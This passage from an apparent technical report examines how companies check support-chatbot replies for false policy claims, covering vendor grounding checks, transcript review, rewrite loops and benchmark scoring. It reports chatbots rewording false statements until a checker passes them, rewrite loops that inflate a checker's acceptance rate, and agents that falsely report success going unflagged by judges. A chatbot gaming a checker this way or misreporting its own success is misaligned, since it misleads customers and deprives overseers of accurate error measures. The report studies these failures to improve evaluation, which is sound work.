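Running the similarity test before the language model saves money, but it catches invented content better than subtle misstatements. "You have 60 days from delivery to return goods" closely resembles an article that says 30 days, so it could pass the first test and never reach the language model. A company that copies the design should send every reply with an amount, a deadline or a condition to the language model.

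Cloud companies also sell live checks. Their documentation describes speeds and settings but doesn't report how often the checks approve false statements in support conversations. Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* gives a response time under 500 milliseconds. The service treats each sentence as one claim and counts a partly wrong sentence as unsupported, which is suitably strict for policy. But its overall score is roughly the share of claims with support, so a reply can score high despite one false promise. A company should therefore turn on the optional score for each claim and act on the lowest.

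Amazon's equivalent can block replies that score below a chosen threshold, or only report them. AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* says that the default version doesn't support conversational use and marks down even reasonable inferences. A support desk needs the newer version and has to specify it again with every update, or the setting reverts to the default. Microsoft's *Groundedness detection* describes a fast mode for live use and a slower one that explains its flags. Both support only English.

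Amazon's logic-based check takes longer, averaging 5–15 seconds per answer according to Bayless and colleagues. Any live check also rules out showing the reply word by word as the model writes it, because the customer could read a false promise before the check finishes.

A faulty set-up can leave replies unchecked without anyone noticing. AWS's *Integrate Automated Reasoning checks in your application* explains that some requests without the right tags succeed but skip the logic check. The response contains no error message, only a usage count of zero, so the company's software should raise an alarm whenever the count is zero.

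False alarms do more harm here than in the other two placements. With the error rates from the earlier example, a live check on 10,000 replies would stop 170 wrong ones and hold up 490 correct ones. If staff took over all 660 chats, the check would be worth running only if the harm from an average wrong reply were at least about four times the cost of a staff conversation.

### On stored transcripts

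Instacart, a grocery-delivery company, scores a sample of stored chats spread across topics. Wu's *Turbocharging Customer Support Chatbot Development with LLM-Based Automated Evaluation* describes language models that judge the chats on yes-or-no criteria, including factual correctness. Because no customer is waiting, there is time for the most elaborate version, in which one model criticises the chatbot from the customer's side, a second defends it, and a third reads both arguments and decides.

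Wu reports over 90% accuracy on criteria that require knowledge of Instacart's business, such as knowing that its shoppers pay with company cards and not the customer's. That figure doesn't show how well the judges catch rare errors. Besides using an automated judge, DoorDash has a team read random transcripts, which can reveal errors the judge misses.

Reviewers with limited time should read the most suspicious chats first, but a language-model judge may be poor at choosing them. Advani tested this on agents that falsely reported success. The 10% of runs that the best judge ranked as most suspicious contained only 13% of the false reports, while a random 10% would contain about 10%. The top 10% from a purpose-built detector contained 72%. About half of the detector's flags were false alarms. Reviewers can tolerate that, but in a live check it would hold up many correct replies.

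### Choosing a response to a flag

Blocking a reply keeps the false statement from reaching the customer but leaves their question unanswered, so the company should usually hand the chat to a person as well. That person needs to see the flagged claim and the policy entry it conflicts with, or they may repeat the mistake.

Prewritten replies avoid some flags altogether. Yelp's *The Evolution of Support* (2026) describes a design in which a language model answers general questions, but requests about cancellations and reviews get prewritten replies because of the financial and legal risk. Someone who knows the policy can approve such a reply once, although it still has to suit the customer's case. The checks Yelp lists for its generated answers cover safety, links and length, so they would not catch a wrong refund period.

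Having the chatbot rewrite a flagged reply keeps the conversation going. Intercom, which sells a support chatbot called Fin, tested a loop in which a checker quotes each unsupported sentence, explains the problem, and has the chatbot try again. If the rewrites keep failing, the question goes to a person after at most three rounds. Parfenov (2025), in *An Actor-Critic Approach to Reduce Hallucinations*, reports that the loop removed 75% of 148 known hallucinations and sent 19% to a person. In the other 6%, the chatbot reworded the false statement until the checker passed it. Every case that went beyond two rounds ended with a person anyway, so a third round didn't help.

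These figures come from a vendor's offline test and probably overstate how well the method works, because Intercom used the checker itself to find some of the 148 errors. The set contained no correct answers, so the test can't show how often the loop would make a correct answer worse.

The best rewrite of a flagged reply is sometimes less definite than the original. When Fin's sources didn't mention a product integration, the checker rejected the statement that the company didn't support it. The chatbot then usually answered that it had no information. A support chatbot should also say it has no information when the reference corpus doesn't address a claim, and offer to ask someone who knows.

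Automatic correction can also introduce an error. Microsoft offers this feature as a preview, and its documentation gives the example of a chatbot that tells a customer the current interest rate is 5%. The correction changes the figure to 4.5%, which the source gives "as of July 2024", but leaves out the date. If the rate has changed since then, the corrected reply is also wrong, even though its figure matches the source.

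Amazon's logic check reports its findings, and the company's own software handles the flagged reply. AWS recommends asking the customer when the answer depends on a missing fact, such as whether they belong to a loyalty scheme. It suggests limiting rewrites to two to five rounds, then sending either a standard message or the best version so far with a warning. For policy claims the standard message is safer, because the best version may still contain a false promise.

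AWS's sample code for combining findings reports the most serious finding for each reply, but it ranks untranslated text as less serious than a valid claim. It could therefore label the earlier reply that promised a courier as valid, unless the company's software also checks the separate list of untranslated claims.

A flag on a stored transcript comes too late to stop the reply, but the company can still send the customer a correction. The promise of six months to return a second kettle is easy to correct the next day, when the customer may not have bought one yet. Someone wrongly refused a return on day 29 of 30 may need an extension, because the correction could arrive after the deadline. Reviewers should therefore start with the flags where a deadline is close. The company also has to decide whether to honour a promise that the customer has already acted on, and it should look for other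 customers who received the same false answer.

### Rewriting until the checker approves

Bayless and colleagues tested what happens when a model keeps rewriting answers until a checker accepts them. They started with the 522 answers from their policy test, a third of which were wrong. Claude Sonnet 3.7 rewrote each rejected answer using the checker's feedback, up to ten times. The set included 14 questions that people had marked as impossible to answer from the source.

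| Checker that guided the rewriting | Accepted at the start | After one round | After ten rounds | Unanswerable questions accepted, of 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 42.0% | 94.6% | 99.8% | 14 |
| Three judges | 23.8% | 68.2% | 77.6% | 9 |
| Logic, three translations | 10.5% | 15.5% | 23.6% | 1 |

The single judge's result was near-perfect, but two stricter checkers rejected many of the answers rewritten for it. The three judges rejected about 44%, and the logic checker rejected about 90%. Not all of the rejected answers are wrong, because both checkers also reject many valid answers. The other checkers rejected between about a quarter and 43% of the answers the logic checker approved.

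The 14 unanswerable questions are better evidence because people labeled them. But Bayless and colleagues count every acceptance as a false approval, even though a rewritten answer would have been correct if it stated that the source didn't address the question.

The checker used for rewriting shouldn't also measure the result, because its acceptance rate can rise even if the answers have only become harder for it to fault. In another test, on policies from six businesses, three rounds of feedback from the logic checker raised its acceptance rate from 10.8% to 43.9%. Many of the rewrites improved the first answer by adding conditions it had left out, but the size of the improvement is uncertain because the same checker was used to measure it.

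A company with a live check can easily underestimate its error rate if it uses the same checker to measure it. In the example of 10,000 replies, about 0.3% of those that pass the check are wrong. If the shop reruns the checker on the replies it sent, it will find almost no errors, because the checker has already passed them all. To measure the true rate, people have to label a random sample of the sent replies. A different checker can help, but it may share some of the first one's weaknesses.

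Airbnb's *From weeks to a day* applies a similar rule to comparisons between versions of a system, treating a difference as not worth acting on if the result reverses under another judge.

Independent measurements of rewriting show weaker results than the single judge's 99.8%. *HalluDetect* (2025) compared versions of a legal chatbot built on a small Llama model. Hallucinations appeared in 60% of chats with the plain version, 57% with an editing step and 50% with a fact-checking step. These percentages are consistent with only 30 chats per version, so chance could easily explain the differences.

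Repeated rewriting can damage correct text. Kim (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition*, had a model convert images of 476 financial tables into web code and revise each result seven times using a judge's feedback. Measured against the correct tables, 42% of the results got worse and 24% improved. A loop without the judge's specific comments did about as much damage, which suggests that repeatedly telling the model to improve its output was enough to cause it. The task is far from customer support, but the finding is a good reason to rewrite only the flagged sentence and then check every claim in the new reply.

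### Adding a claim score to a benchmark

A service-agent benchmark could keep its end-state score, which grades the final database, and add a claim score for what the agent told the customer. A run would get a claim score of 1 if the policy and the customer's record supported every policy claim, and 0 otherwise.

A benchmark supplies a fixed policy, a customer record and a date, so its reference needs little upkeep. After each run, software would extract the agent's policy claims and check each one against the database as it stood when the agent made the claim, because a later refund or cancellation may have changed the facts that decided eligibility. DoorDash's release tests already work similarly. Mock tools return controlled data, and a judge looks for statements that the data doesn't support.

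The tasks also need questions that lead the agent to state a rule. A simulated customer who has just returned a kettle might ask what the return window would be for a replacement.

This table shows invented results for 100 runs.

| | Every claim supported | At least one claim not supported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| End state right | 62 | 18 | 80 |
| End state wrong | 9 | 11 | 20 |
| Total | 71 | 29 | 100 |

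The benchmark should report all three rates: 80% for the end state, 71% for claims and 62% for both. Averaging the first two would hide the 18 successful runs in which the agent told the customer something unsupported. The combined 62%, like Cao and colleagues' multiplied score, doesn't show whether the agent needs better actions or better answers. An agent that makes no policy claims gets a claim score of 100%, so the benchmark should also report the number of claims per run, with separate counts of contradicted claims and claims that the policy doesn't address.

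The report should also include the checker's error rates. If the checker wrongly flags 5% of runs in which every claim is supported, a perfect agent will average only 95%. People should label some runs from every agent, because the checker may grade one agent's style more harshly than another's.

Developers will tune their agents to any checker the benchmark's maintainers publish, so the maintainers could release one checker for development and use a different one, calibrated on fresh human labels, for the official results.
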